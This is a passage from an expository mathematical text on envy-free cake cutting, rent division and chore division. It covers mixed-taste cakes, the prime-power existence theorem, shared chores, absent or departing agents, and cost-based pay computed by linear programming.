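| Nobody chooses the most expensive room while another is free | Fixed rent | Rooms so good that someone would take them even then | The same |
| Some price is too high whenever another room costs nothing or less | Fixed rent, negative rents allowed | Tenants who want a particular room at any price | An envy-free assignment, perhaps with negative rents |
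| Nobody wants an object at the maximum price, and everyone wants something if an object is free | No fixed total | Traders who want a particular object at any price | An envy-free assignment with at least one free object |
| At least n − 1 agents meet the compensation assumption | Fixed budget of pay | Budgets too small to make up for a bad task | An envy-free assignment with no negative pay |

None of these conditions is necessary. Su's weaker condition fails for the three identical tenants when the rent is 1,000, yet they have an envy-free split with positive rents. Segal-Halevi's condition fails if one tenant wants only room 1 and another wants only room 2, whatever the rents, even though these two will never envy each other. Su left open how much further the condition could be weakened without allowing negative rents, and Segal-Halevi asks more generally what condition is necessary for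 rental harmony.

Considering identical tenants gives part of an answer. Suppose a condition on individual tenants guarantees that any group who meet it can avoid envy. It must then guarantee this for a house full of identical tenants, who can avoid envy only at rents that make them indifferent between all the rooms. So for every tenant who meets the condition, some list of rents must make that tenant indifferent between all the rooms.

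That is also enough with two rooms, again by cut and choose, but not with three. Suppose each of three tenants wants only room 1, except at one list of rents, different for each tenant, where they are indifferent between all three rooms. Their preferences are closed, but whatever the rents are, at least two of the tenants want only room 1.

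## What if some agents would rather have no piece at all?

The existence theorem for cakes assumes that nobody chooses an empty piece. This may be false if part of the cake is unpleasant. Segal-Halevi gives the examples of a cake with burnt parts, an inherited estate on which some plots cost more in tax than they are worth, and a pile of dishes that most of a family hates washing but one member finds relaxing. In these cases nothing can be thrown away, so the agents have to divide the whole cake into n pieces, one each, some of which may be empty.

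### A cake that nobody likes

If every agent dislikes every part of the cake, any empty piece is among each agent's favourites. This is the free-room condition with length in place of rent, so the proof of rental harmony also shows that a wholly bad cake has a contiguous envy-free division for any number of agents. Segal-Halevi credits this result to Su.

The condition is easier to accept here than it was for rooms, because two empty pieces of cake really are the same.

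Suppose Alice, Betty and Cem now dislike the cake in the places where they used to like it, so that Betty dislikes the right side most and Cem the left. Cuts at 0.4 and 0.6 are envy-free. Betty takes the left piece, which she values at −0.16, compared with −0.20 for the middle and −0.64 for the right. Cem's values are the mirror image of hers, so he takes the right piece. Alice takes the middle piece, which is the shortest.

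### Mixed tastes

The problem is no harder when some agents like all of the cake and the others dislike all of it. If three of six agents like it, those three can divide the whole cake among themselves without envy, and the other three are happy to take empty pieces. The difficulty comes from agents who like some parts of the cake and dislike others.

If we divide the parts that somebody likes among the agents who like them, and the rest among everyone, the agents' pieces might not be connected, as Segal-Halevi points out. The known moving-knife procedures for three agents don't work either, because they require that a larger piece is never worse or, for a bad cake, never better.

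With two agents, cut and choose still works. A cutter who prefers the whole cake to nothing can find a suitable cut as before. A cutter who would rather have nothing prefers the left-hand piece when the cut is at 0, because that piece is empty, and the right-hand piece when the cut is at 1. The preference switches sides, so this cutter is also indifferent between the two pieces at some cut in between.

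With three agents, mixed tastes can break both of the boundary rules we have used so far. Suppose an agent values the three thirds of the cake at 1, −3 and 1, with the value spread evenly within each third. Piece 3 is empty, and we move the cut between pieces 1 and 2:

| Cut | Piece 1 | Piece 2 | Piece 3 | Favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1 | −2 | 0 | 1 |
| 1/2 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 3 |
| 2/3 | −2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

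A Sperner labelling never has a 3 on this side of the triangle, but the rule for free rooms allows only 3s between that side's ends.

### The prime-power theorem

Segal-Halevi proved that three agents can always divide a mixed cake without envy, and conjectured that the same is true for any number n of agents. Meunier and Zerbib proved it for n = 4 and for every prime n. Avvakumov and Karasev settled the question by proving that an envy-free division always exists if n is a power of a prime, and that for every other n there are preferences for which none exists. So an envy-free division is guaranteed for 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 or 9 agents, but not for 6, 10 or 12.

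The theorem has four assumptions:

- In every division, each agent has at least one favourite.
- An agent's favourites depend on the division and not on how we number the pieces. In particular, an agent who likes one empty piece likes all of them.
- Preferences are closed. A piece whose length shrinks to zero counts as converging to an empty piece.
- If all n pieces are non-empty, nobody's favourite is to have nothing.

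Panina and Živaljević (2021), in *Envy-Free Division via Configuration Spaces*, illustrate why some restriction on empty pieces is needed with people who always want the end slice of a loaf. If three people want only end slices, even empty ones, no division satisfies them all, because a loaf has only two ends. But suppose they like both ends equally and consider all empty pieces the same. Then we can satisfy everyone by making both cuts at 0. The first piece is an empty end slice, the second is just as good because it is also empty, and the third is the whole loaf, which includes the other end.

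The fourth assumption excludes a cake that the agents would refuse however it was cut, such as the poisoned cake in Meunier and Zerbib's example. The assumption still allows for a guest who dislikes the cake but, if no piece is empty, will accept the smallest one to avoid offending the cook.

If the agents may throw pieces away, the number of agents no longer matters. To prove this, Avvakumov and Karasev ignore any preference for a piece shorter than some small ε, and count the longest piece as the favourite of any agent left without one. Gale's theorem then gives an assignment, and they let ε shrink to 0. Anyone who dislikes their assigned piece in the limit must be content with no piece, so they throw it away.

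### Three agents

When nothing can be thrown away, the proofs use the fact that several points on the boundary of the simplex represent the same division. For three agents, (0, 0.2, 0.8), (0.2, 0, 0.8) and (0.2, 0.8, 0) all represent a single cut at 0.2. An agent who wants the empty piece must name piece 1 at the first point, piece 2 at the second and piece 3 at the third.

We can see the effect by going once round the triangle, from corner 1 to 2 to 3 and back to 1, and writing down the label of an agent's favourite piece as we go. We count one turn each time the labels go through 1, 2, 3 and back to 1, and minus one turn each time they do so in the opposite order.

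| What the agent wants when a piece is empty | Favourites in order | Turns |
|---|---|---|
| The longest piece | 1, 2, 3, 1 | 1 |
| Nothing | 3, 1, 2, 3 | 1 |
| Nearly all of the cake, or else nothing | 1, 3, 2, 1, 3, 2, 1 | −2 |

The number of turns is always 1 plus a multiple of 3. This also holds for a group of agents with different preferences if we use the map h from Gale's proof, which sends each cut to the average of the agents' weights on each piece.

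At corner 1, pieces 2 and 3 are both empty and have equal weight, so h(x) is on the line through corner 1 and the centre. If it is at the centre, we already have the point we want. Otherwise, it can be on either side of the centre. Corner 2 represents the same division, so there h(x) is in the matching position on the line through corner 2 and the centre. As x moves along this side of the triangle, h(x) therefore makes a third of a turn around the centre, plus or minus a whole number of turns.

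The other two sides represent the same divisions and contribute the same amount. On the side from corner 3 to corner 1, the cut moves the opposite way, but the numbering of the pieces also reverses the direction of turning, so the two reversals cancel. The total for the three sides is 1 plus a multiple of 3, which can't be 0, so the map must reach the centre somewhere in the triangle. The weights at that point lead to an assignment as before.

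Segal-Halevi's proof assigns an owner to each grid point, and points that represent the same division must have the same owner. The triangular grid we used for Alice, Betty and Cem doesn't meet this requirement, because Betty owned (2, 1, 0) and Cem owned (2, 0, 1), although both points represent a single cut at 2/3. Barycentric subdivision meets it because points that represent the same division are always of the same type.

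### Why powers of primes are special

The number of turns is the mapping degree of h on the boundary. With more agents, we can track the degree as we deform the identity map, whose degree is 1, into h. The deformation keeps the symmetry between points that represent the same division. The degree can change only when the image of some boundary point passes through the centre, and the images of all the matching points pass through it at the same time.

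A division into k non-empty pieces appears at "n choose k" points, one for each way to choose which k of the n numbered pieces are non-empty.

| Agents | Points for a division into 1, 2, …, n − 1 pieces | Largest common factor |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3, 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4, 6, 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 5, 10, 10, 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 6, 15, 20, 15, 6 | 1 |
| 7 | 7, 21, 35, 35, 21, 7 | 7 |
| 8 | 8, 28, 56, 70, 56, 28, 8 | 2 |
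| 9 | 9, 36, 84, 126, 126, 84, 36, 9 | 3 |
| 10 | 10, 45, 120, 210, 252, 210, 120, 45, 10 | 1 |

If n is a power of a prime p, all the numbers in its row are multiples of p. Otherwise they have no common factor above 1.

If each matching point changed the degree by the same amount, the total change would be a multiple of one of these numbers, and the theorem would follow immediately. But the symmetry is too weak to guarantee equal changes when two or more pieces are empty, so Avvakumov and Karasev have to count more carefully.

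Suppose four agents face a division into two non-empty pieces. It appears at six points, one on each edge of the tetrahedron. Two faces meet at an edge, so a small patch of the boundary around each point has two halves. In each half, one of the two empty pieces has grown into a crumb, and the other is still empty. The crumb can be to the left of both large pieces, between them or to their right. In each case there are four places for the remaining empty piece, so there are four matching half-patches. Let a, b and c be the amounts that a single half-patch adds to the degree when the crumb is on the left, in the middle and on the right. The total change is then

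4(a + b + c).

These amounts may be fractions, but the two halves around each point add up to a whole number. If both empty pieces are on the far left, the crumb is on the left in both halves, so 2a is a whole number. Likewise, 2b and 2c are whole numbers, so the total change, 2(2a + 2b + 2c), is even.

Similar calculations show that the change is also even for divisions into one or three pieces. The degree starts at 1 and changes only by even numbers, so it can't reach 0. Avvakumov and Karasev show that when the number of agents is a power of a prime p, the changes are multiples of p, so the degree is always 1 plus a multiple of p.

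### Six agents who can't agree

For six agents, the numbers of matching points are 6, 15 and 20, and

1 + 20 − 15 − 6 = 0.

Avvakumov and Karasev use sums like this to construct their counterexamples. They start with the identity map and choose a division, say into three non-empty pieces. They pull the images of its 20 matching points through the centre, which raises or lowers the degree by 20. If they need the opposite sign, they first reflect the map near those points. Such steps for divisions into three, four and five pieces can bring the degree to 0.

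A map with degree 0 on the boundary can be extended to the whole simplex without touching the centre. As before, such an extension gives identical agents for whom no division is envy-free.

The reflections are harder to arrange when n is even. A map that respects every reordering of the pieces can be reflected only by reversing all the directions within a face at once. This changes the sign only if the number of non-empty pieces is even. That is enough for odd n, because a division into k pieces appears at as many points as a division into n − k pieces, and either k or n − k is even. It isn't enough for n = 6, because only divisions into one, three or five pieces appear at 6 or 20 points.

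Avvakumov and Karasev couldn't find a fully symmetric map of degree 0 for six agents by hand, but dividing a cake doesn't require one. Moving the empty pieces around never changes the left-to-right order of the others, so the map has to respect fewer symmetries. They can then reverse just one direction within a face, which always changes the sign. A corner has no direction to reverse, so they get the number 6 from divisions into five pieces instead.

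### Other kinds of symmetry

An envy-free division can exist even when people's preferences depend on how the pieces are numbered, as long as there is enough symmetry of another kind. In *Cooperative Envy-Free Division*, Jojić, Panina and Živaljević (2023) imagine people sitting at a round table, where the host can put each piece on any plate. Someone who hopes to trade with their neighbours may want as much chocolate as possible on their own plate and the two beside it, so they might choose an empty plate between two rich slices over an empty plate elsewhere. An envy-free division exists for a prime number of people if nobody's preferences change when the host rotates all the plates together. For p² people, where p is prime, the same holds for p tables of p plates if preferences also stay the same when the tables are rotated.

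The prime-power theorem is also a special case of a result about thieves dividing a stolen necklace with several kinds of gem. Jojić, Panina and Živaljević (2019), in *Splitting Necklaces, with Constraints*, prove that if there are r thieves and m kinds of gem, and r is a power of a prime, then (r − 1)(m + 1) cuts are enough to give every thief an equal amount of each kind and a share they don't want to swap. The thieves can also receive nearly equal numbers of pieces. When m = 0, there are no gems to count, so r − 1 cuts are enough and each thief gets one piece, as with a cake.

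### Why chores and rooms are different

None of this helps with paid chores or rooms, where each number refers to a particular item. If all agents want only chore 1 at every pay vector, no assignment is envy-free, even with two agents, because they never want different chores. This is true even though their preferences are closed and each agent always has a favourite.

Avvakumov and Karasev give a similar example for three identical agents, in which all empty pieces are equally good. The agents always like piece 1, and they like another piece only if that piece and piece 1 are both empty. They never like all three pieces at the same point. These preferences break the second assumption for cakes. At (0, 0.2, 0.8) the agents want the empty piece, but at (0.2, 0, 0.8) they want the left-hand slice, although both points divide the cake in the same way.

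For chores, such a change is unsurprising. Suppose that exams, admissions and the seminar pay 0, 60 and 240. Moving the 60 from admissions to exams changes what people are offered, so someone who would choose the chore that pays 60 before the move needn't choose it afterwards. A theorem about chores or rooms therefore needs some other restriction, such as the unpaid-chore condition or one of the conditions on rent.

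### Agents who put values on pieces

The six agents in the counterexample have the same preferences, and their favourite pieces may depend on the whole division. If identical agents instead simply add up the values of the parts, an envy-free division exists for any number n of agents. Let V(t) be the value of the cake from 0 to t, and let T be the value of the whole cake. For i = 1, …, n − 1, we put the i-th cut at the first point where V(t) = iT/n. These points are in the right order because V is continuous and starts at 0. Every piece is then worth T/n, even if V goes up and down along the way, so no agent envies another.

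There is also a positive result for agents with different values. Barman and Verma (2025), in *Fair Division Beyond Monotone Valuations with Applications to Equitable Graph Partitioning*, prove that a contiguous envy-free division exists for any number of agents under three conditions:

- The value of a piece changes continuously with its ends, and an empty piece is worth 0.
- Two neighbouring intervals together are never worth more than the sum of their separate values.
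- Each agent values the whole cake at 0 or more.

The proof needs only one new step. The values of the non-empty pieces add up to at least the value of the whole cake, which is at least 0. So some non-empty piece is worth 0 or more, which is at least as good as an empty piece. The owner of a grid point can therefore always name a non-empty favourite, so the labels follow Sperner's rule.

This covers an inherited estate if each heir thinks the whole estate is worth at least its tax, even though some plots aren't. The second condition allows an heir who already has one field to benefit less from the field next to it. It excludes an agent who wants nearly all of the cake or nothing, because that agent values the whole at more than the sum of its parts.

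The third condition is important. The agent who values the thirds at 1, −3 and 1 values the whole cake at −1, and if the cut is at 1/2, both non-empty pieces are worse for this agent than nothing. None of these results covers six agents with different additive values when some of them dislike the whole cake but like parts of it. It seems to be an open question whether such agents can always avoid envy.

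### Things that can't be cut

Barman and Verma also apply their theorem to indivisible items. They represent the items as equal strips of a cake and find an envy-free division, which may cut through some of the strips. If an interval contains 40% of an item, they treat this as a 40% chance of receiving the item, and an agent's value for the interval is the agent's average value over the possible outcomes. They then give each divided item to one agent. Any remaining envy between two agents can be eliminated by adding or removing at most one item in the envious agent's bundle and at most two in the other agent's.

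A stronger result holds for chores in a row when each agent must take a block of consecutive chores without pay and extra chores never make a block better. *Connected EF1 Allocations Exist in Discrete Chore Cutting* proves that any number of agents can divide the chores so that anyone who envies another agent would stop if they dropped one chore from an end of their own block. For example, if three agents split four equally unpleasant chores, someone has to do two, but they would envy nobody after dropping one.

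The proof uses the Simmons–Su method with knives that move in half-steps. A knife is either between two chores or on top of one, and then that chore temporarily belongs to neither block. The owners choose their favourite blocks by adjusted cost, and the final step turns a fully labelled cell into a division of whole chores.

Ayumi Igarashi had already used this approach for desirable items, where envy must disappear when an item is removed from the other agent's block. Her adjusted values depend only on the items between two knives, whereas the adjusted costs for chores also depend on the chore just to the left of the block. The paper notes that Vittorio Bilò, Martin Loebl and Cosimo Vinci had independently proved the same result earlier, in a study of agents for whom more items may be better or worse.

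## What if a chore needs several people, or one agent is absent?

So far we have assumed that there are as many chores as agents and that we know every agent's preferences. But an exam may need two people to run it, and a department may have to set the pay without knowing the preferences of a colleague on leave. Envy-free assignments exist in these cases too, and the proofs need only small changes.

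### Sharing a chore

Suppose a department has 300 to divide between chore X, which needs two people, and chore Y, which needs one. The two people on X share its pay equally. If X gets 60% of the budget, they earn 90 each, and the person on Y earns 120.

Ana becomes willing to do X when its share of the budget reaches 0.4, Ben when it reaches 0.5 and Cleo when it reaches 0.7. At exactly that share, each is indifferent between the chores.

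| X's share of the budget | Want X | Want Y |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.4 | Nobody | Ana, Ben, Cleo |
| Between 0.4 and 0.5 | Ana | Ben, Cleo |
| Between 0.5 and 0.7 | Ana, Ben | Cleo |
| Above 0.7 | Ana, Ben, Cleo | Nobody |

At least two people want X when its share is 0.5 or more, and at least one wants Y when X's share is 0.7 or less, so any share for X from 0.5 to 0.7 works. Ana and Ben each earn between 75 and 105, and Cleo earns between 90 and 150.

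Azrieli and Shmaya prove that suitable pay exists for any number of chores, as long as the chores need n people in total. The same conditions apply as before: everyone always has a favourite, preferences are closed, and nobody wants an unpaid chore.

### The trouble with copies

If the agents are quasi-linear, we can split X into two slots, X₁ and X₂, and use the theorem for three agents and three chores. Such agents never choose a slot when an identical one pays more, so the two slots must end up with the same pay.

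If Ana's favourites depend on the whole pay vector, however, we know her choices only when both people on X earn the same amount. To apply the theorem, we also need her favourites when their pay differs, for example when X₁ pays 100, X₂ pays 80 and Y pays 120. Azrieli and Shmaya conclude that there is no straightforward way to turn preferences over items into preferences over slots.

A careless rule for inventing the missing preferences would break the proof. Suppose we count anyone who likes X at its total pay as liking both slots. Ana might then like X₂ when it pays nothing, which violates the unpaid-chore condition. Even if both slots paid something, she could get 20 for the same work that earns Ben 160.

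A better rule works for chores. If Ana likes X at its total pay, we count her as liking the better-paid slot, or both slots if they pay the same. These preferences are closed. She never likes an unpaid slot, because the better-paid slot pays nothing only when X itself is unpaid. The theorem then gives every slot to someone who likes it. Since nobody likes a worse-paid slot, the slots of each chore must pay the same.

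The corresponding rule for rooms, in which agents like the cheapest place in a room, has a problem because one place in a shared room may be free while another is not, and an agent who dislikes the room at its total rent may not want the free place. Azrieli and Shmaya's proof starts with rooms and doesn't use places at all.

### Counting takers

Suppose each room has a fixed number of places, n in total, and every agent likes every free room. The takers of a set T of rooms are the agents who like at least one room in T. Let K_T be the region of the simplex where T has at least as many takers as places. K_T is closed because preferences are closed and there are only finitely many ways to choose the takers and the rooms they like.

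If every set of rooms has enough takers at the same rents, we can fill every place with someone who likes it. This is Hall's marriage theorem with capacities. Because the rents are now fixed, we can safely list each place separately and use the ordinary version of the theorem.

The remaining step is to find a point that belongs to every K_T, and Azrieli and Shmaya use balanced collections to do this. A collection of sets is balanced if we can give each set a non-negative weight so that, for every room, the weights of the sets containing that room add up to 1. With three rooms, the sets {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3} are balanced, with weights of ½. The sets {1, 2} and {3} are also balanced, with weights of 1. But {1, 2} and {1, 3} are not balanced, because rooms 2 and 3 would require both sets to have a weight of 1, and the total for room 1 would then be 2.

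At any rents, a balanced collection contains some set with at least as many agents who like a room in it as it has places. To see why, suppose each agent names one room they like. For each set, we multiply its weight by the number of agents who named a room in it, then add up the results. Each agent contributes exactly 1, so the total is n. Counting places instead of agents also gives n. If every set had fewer agents than places, the first total would be smaller than the second.

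The last result needed is the KKMS theorem, Lloyd Shapley's 1973 extension of the KKM theorem. In it, every set of items has a region of the simplex, not just each single item. The regions must be all closed or all open. If every point x belongs to the region of some set whose items all have positive coordinates at x, then some point belongs to all the regions of a balanced collection. As McGinnis and Zerbib note, the KKM theorem is the special case in which only single items have non-empty regions. The only balanced collection of single items is the one that contains them all.

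Azrieli and Shmaya apply this theorem to the regions where a set has too few takers, which are open because they are the complements of the closed sets K_T. We have just seen that no point belongs to all such regions for a balanced collection, so the assumption of the KKMS theorem must fail at some point. At the rents given by that point, no set made up only of rooms that cost something has too few takers. A set that includes a free room can't have too few takers either, because all n agents like that room. So every set has enough takers at these rents, and all the places can be filled by Hall's theorem.

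Converting pay into rents, as described earlier, then gives the result for chores. In the example, X has enough takers when its share is at least 0.5, and Y has enough when X's share is at most 0.7. {X} and {Y} form a balanced collection, so these two regions cover the whole segment. They overlap from 0.5 to 0.7.

### Aiming at another point

Meunier and Su prove a similar theorem without using KKMS. In their version, a company has a fixed wage budget and needs a certain number of workers at each of its factories. All workers at the same factory earn the same wage, and nobody wants to work for nothing.

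Gale's averaging method also proves the result. The averaged map reaches every point of the simplex, not only the centre, so we can choose a point whose coordinates are proportional to the number of people each chore needs. If X needs two people and Y needs one, this point is (2/3, 1/3), and the three agents' weights add up to 2 on X and 1 on Y.

In general, the total weight on any set of chores equals the number of places in that set. Each agent has only one unit of weight, so at least that many agents must be willing to take a chore in the set. Hall's theorem with capacities then gives an assignment, and taking the usual limit makes it exact.

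### Cutting the cake while someone is away

Woodall's theorem about an agent with unknown preferences also covers an agent who is absent. The other n − 1 agents can cut the cake so that, whichever piece the absent agent takes, they can share the rest without envy. Asada and colleagues proved a version for rent.

The proof averages the weights of the n − 1 known agents. At some cut, this average is the centre of the simplex. The known agents have n − 1 units of weight altogether, spread equally over n pieces, so each piece has a weight of

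(n − 1)/n,

which is less than 1. Any k of these agents have k units between them, and k pieces are not enough to hold that weight. So the k agents must like at least k + 1 pieces between them.

After the absent agent takes any piece, any k of the others still like at least k of the remaining pieces, so by Hall's theorem each can get a different piece they like. Taking the usual limit makes this exact. Here we keep a recurring pattern of who likes which pieces, rather than a single matching, so that every assignment the pattern allows remains envy-free.

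The known agents must be hungry and have closed preferences. The absent agent only needs a favourite among the pieces on offer. For chores, one person may therefore be happy to work for nothing, since we can treat that person as absent. Two absent agents would be too many, because both might want the same piece.

Suppose Cem is away when Alice and Betty cut their cake. If they cut at 1/√7 and 2/√7 (about 0.378 and 0.756), Alice is indifferent between the left and middle pieces, which have the same length. Betty values the middle and right pieces at 3/7 each and the left piece at 1/7.

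| Cem takes | Alice gets | Betty gets |
|---|---|---|
| Left | Middle | Right |
| Middle | Left | Right |
| Right | Left | Middle |

Cem likes the left piece best and values it at about 0.61. He valued his piece at only 0.51 when the cuts were at 0.3 and 0.7, so being the chooser is again an advantage.

Asada and colleagues finish the proof slightly differently. They add the absent agent to the table of weights, as though that person liked all the pieces equally. In the example, this gives:

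| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cem | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Alice | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Betty | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Every row and column adds up to 1, so the table is a weighted average of assignments. Cem's entries are all positive, so for each piece, at least one of these assignments gives it to Cem and gives Alice and Betty pieces they like.

For rent division, the n − 1 known tenants must meet the free-room condition. The averaged map no longer sends each face of the simplex into itself, but its degree on the boundary is still nonzero, so the map reaches the centre. The rest of the proof is the same.

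Florian Frick, Kelsey Houston-Edwards and Frédéric Meunier ask in *Achieving rental harmony with a secretive roommate* whether this result extends to shared rooms. Combining the two arguments shows that it does. We aim the average of the n − 1 known agents at the point where each room's coordinate is its number of places divided by n. Each place then has weight (n − 1)/n. Any k known agents must like rooms with at least k + 1 places in total, so one place can go to the absent agent.

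The same argument works for chores. The department can set the pay for X and Y while Cleo is away by giving X exactly half the budget. Ana then wants X, and Ben is happy with either chore. Ben does Y if Cleo chooses X, and joins Ana on X if Cleo chooses Y. With the preferences in the first table, Cleo chooses Y and earns 150, the most she could earn from Y in any envy-free assignment.

### Two candidates for each agent

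Panina and Živaljević call the absent agent a dragon, who arrives after the others have cut the cake and grabs a piece. They show that each of the other agents can know in advance that they will get one of two particular pieces. Alice will get the left or middle piece, and Betty will get the middle or right.

If we draw each agent as a line between their two pieces, the lines form a tree, which is a connected network with no loops. For Alice and Betty, it looks like this:

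```
Left ---Alice--- Middle ---Betty--- Right
```

After the dragon takes a piece, each agent takes the end of their line that is farther from that piece along the tree. No two agents take the same piece, because a tree has only one route from any piece to the dragon's.

Such a tree exists because any k agents together like at least k + 1 pieces. Panina and Živaljević use a lemma by Alexander Postnikov, who showed that we can reduce each agent's list to two pieces without breaking this rule. The lines joining each agent's two pieces can't form a loop, because a loop of k lines would connect only k pieces. A network with n pieces, n − 1 lines and no loops is always a tree.

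Panina and Živaljević also allow agents to prefer empty pieces, provided n is a power of a prime. As in the prime-power theorem, an agent who likes one empty piece must like them all.

### When someone will leave

Suppose n agents cut a cake into n − 1 pieces, knowing that one of them will leave but not who. Meunier and Su prove that the cake can be cut so that, whoever leaves, the remaining agents can each take a piece without envy. They compare this to the television show *Survivor*, in which a group votes one member off the island.

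The proof uses the same averages, but this time there are n units of weight on n − 1 pieces. Each piece has a weight of

n/(n − 1),

which is more than 1. Any k pieces therefore hold more than k units, so at least k + 1 agents like one or more of them. After one agent leaves, at least k are left. Applying Hall's theorem to the pieces instead of the agents gives each piece to a different person who likes it.

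All n agents must be hungry and have closed preferences, because any of them may stay. The theorem also holds for paid chores under the unpaid-chore condition. Meunier and Su state a version for k roommates and k − 1 rooms. Some algorithms for small groups also use this kind of division.

If one of Alice, Betty and Cem is going to leave, they need to make one cut. Cem's halfway point is at about 0.29, Alice's is at 0.5 and Betty's is at about 0.71. They must cut at 0.5:

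- If Alice leaves, Cem takes the left piece and Betty the right.
- If Betty leaves, Cem takes the left piece and Alice the right.
- If Cem leaves, Alice takes the left piece and Betty the right.

If they cut further to the left, Alice and Betty would both want the right-hand piece, which is a problem if Cem leaves. If they cut further to the right, Alice and Cem would both want the left-hand piece.

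Panina and Živaljević extend this result to agents who may prefer empty pieces, as long as the number of pieces is a power of a prime. Six such agents can't always divide a cake into six pieces without envy, but they can always cut it into five pieces that any five of them can share without envy.

McGinnis and Zerbib describe a related theorem by Pablo Soberón, in which n agents divide a cake into k pieces and some of them may not be hungry. If every group of n − k + 1 agents includes at least one who is hungry, the cake can be cut so that k of the agents each receive a favourite piece. With five agents and three pieces, for example, two of the agents may not be hungry. Unlike in Meunier and Su's theorem, we can't choose which agents go without a piece.

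### How much uncertainty is too much?

Meunier and Su's method also works when the numbers of agents and pieces differ by more. If p agents cut a cake into k pieces, where k is at least p, they can prepare for the loss of any (k − p)/p pieces, rounded up. For example, two agents can cut a cake into five pieces so that, if any two disappear, each can take one of the remaining three without envying the other or wanting a missing piece. Similarly, if k agents cut a cake into q pieces, any (k − q)/q agents, rounded up, can leave.

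Meunier and Su conjecture that these numbers are the best possible, and prove it in the smallest interesting cases. With two agents and four pieces, the formula allows for the loss of one piece. To survive the loss of any two, each agent would need at least three equally good favourites. Suppose Ana values the whole cake evenly, and Ben values only the left half, also evenly. Ben's three favourites must contain equal amounts of the left half, so each contains at most 1/6 of the cake from that half. The first two of them lie entirely in the left half, so each is at most 1/6 long. Ana's three favourites are the longest pieces, so each is at least 1/4 long. Since there are only four pieces, Ana's favourites must include at least one of those two, so no such division exists.

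With four agents and two pieces, the formula allows one agent to leave, and an example shows why it can't allow any two to leave. Suppose the agents are numbered from left to right by their halfway points, which all differ, and each prefers the piece that contains their own. If the cut is to the left of agent 3's halfway point, agents 3 and 4 both want the right-hand piece, so they can't both be satisfied if agents 1 and 2 leave. If the cut is anywhere else, agents 1 and 2 both want the left-hand piece, so they can't both be satisfied if agents 3 and 4 leave.

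### Finding the cuts or the pay

Azrieli and Shmaya prove that the right rents exist, but not how to find them. They point out that Shapley's proof of the KKMS theorem uses a relative of Sperner's lemma, which could find approximate rents. Once we know the rents, matching agents to places is easy. Asada and colleagues likewise prove only that a suitable division exists.

*Achieving rental harmony with a secretive roommate* supplies a search procedure. For three tenants, it reduces the problem to Sperner's lemma. The two known tenants each name a room they like at every grid point, and we combine their answers into a single label:

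| Rooms named, in either order | Label |
|---|---|
| 1 and 1, or 1 and 2 | 3 |
| 2 and 2, or 2 and 3 | 1 |
| 3 and 3, or 3 and 1 | 2 |

If we make suitable choices at the corners of the large triangle, where two rooms are free, and renumber those corners, this is a Sperner labelling. A walk through the doors therefore finds a small triangle with all three labels. Neither tenant named only room 1 in this small triangle, because nobody names room 1 at its corner labelled 1. The same is true of rooms 2 and 3, so each tenant names at least two rooms. Between them they name all three, since each label requires someone to name a particular room. Whichever room the third tenant takes, the other two can each have a different room that they named. The same table works for a cake with hungry agents.

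For more tenants, the procedure follows the averaged map. We draw a route from corner 1 of the simplex to the midpoint between corners 1 and 2, then to the centre of the triangle with corners 1, 2 and 3, and so on to the centre of the simplex. The search goes through the cells that the map sends onto some part of this route. If we adjust the route slightly to avoid ties, each cell on the search path has exactly two neighbours on that path, except the cells at its ends. As in the walk through the house, the search can't return to a cell it has already visited, and it ends at a cell whose image contains the centre.

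The result is approximate, and the search needs more answers than the Simmons–Su method because all n − 1 known agents must label each point it reaches. Meunier and Su say that a similar path-following method can find the cells in their proofs, including those for shared chores and for an agent who leaves. Panina and Živaljević prove their results on empty pieces using a topological theorem by Aleksei Volovikov, and don't give a search procedure.

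## How is the pay calculated when each agent can put a cost on each chore?

The existence proofs use only the agents' favourites, but finding suitable pay may require asking agents for their favourites at many pay vectors. In *Which Is the Fairest (Rent Division) of Them All?*, Gal, Mash and colleagues (2017) consider this too cumbersome in practice. Quasi-linear agents can instead state one cost for each chore, and a computer can then use these costs to find exactly envy-free pay.

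Suppose Ana, Ben and Cem have 310 to divide among taking minutes, marking essays and drawing up a timetable. Their costs are:

| | Minutes | Marking | Timetable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20 | 90 | 60 |
| Ben | 40 | 70 | 80 |
| Cem | 30 | 100 | 40 |

The cheapest assignment gives Ana the minutes, Ben the marking and Cem the timetable, at a total cost of 130. The other five assignments cost between 160 and 200.

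### Start with the cheapest assignment

As with the university department, only an assignment with the lowest total cost can be envy-free. In an envy-free assignment, no agent would be better off with another chore and its pay. Since the total pay is the same for every assignment, no other assignment can have a lower total cost.

If two assignments tie for cheapest, any pay that makes one envy-free also makes the other envy-free, as Procaccia and colleagues show. Because the first is envy-free, no agent gains more from the chore they get in the second. The agents' total gain is the same in both, so each agent must be equally happy with their chore in either assignment. We can therefore choose a cheapest assignment before calculating the pay.

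With three agents, we can check all six assignments by hand. With ten agents, there are more than 3.6 million, but the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for this problem, finds a cheapest one without listing them all.

### How duality supplies the pay

We still need to show that suitable pay exists for the cheapest assignment. We can prove this using linear programming, the study of how to maximise or minimise a linear quantity under linear constraints.

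Suppose agents can share chores, with the fractions adding up to 1 for each agent and for each chore. These fractions form a doubly stochastic matrix, which is a weighted average of ordinary assignments. At least one of those assignments costs no more than the average, so sharing chores can't reduce the minimum cost.

Every linear programme has a partner, called its dual. Here the dual has a number p(j) for each chore and a number uᵢ for each agent, and we make

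(sum of the p(j)) − (sum of the uᵢ)

as large as possible while keeping uᵢ ≥ p(j) − cᵢ(j) for every agent and chore, where cᵢ(j) is the cost of chore j to agent i. We can think of p(j) as pay and uᵢ as the amount by which agent i comes out ahead.

For any assignment, adding up the constraints for the chores that the agents do shows that the quantity above is at most the assignment's total cost. By the duality theorem, the maximum of this quantity equals the minimum total cost. So at the maximum, the constraints for the chores done in a minimum-cost assignment must hold with equality. Each agent is then ahead by exactly uᵢ on their own chore and by at most uᵢ on any other, so nobody is envious.

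### From pay differences to a budget

Each comparison between two chores limits the difference in their pay.

| Agent and chore | Compared with | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, minutes | Marking | Marking pays at most 70 more than minutes |
| Ana, minutes | Timetable | Timetable pays at most 40 more than minutes |
| Ben, marking | Minutes | Marking pays at least 30 more than minutes |
| Ben, marking | Timetable | Timetable pays at most 10 more than marking |
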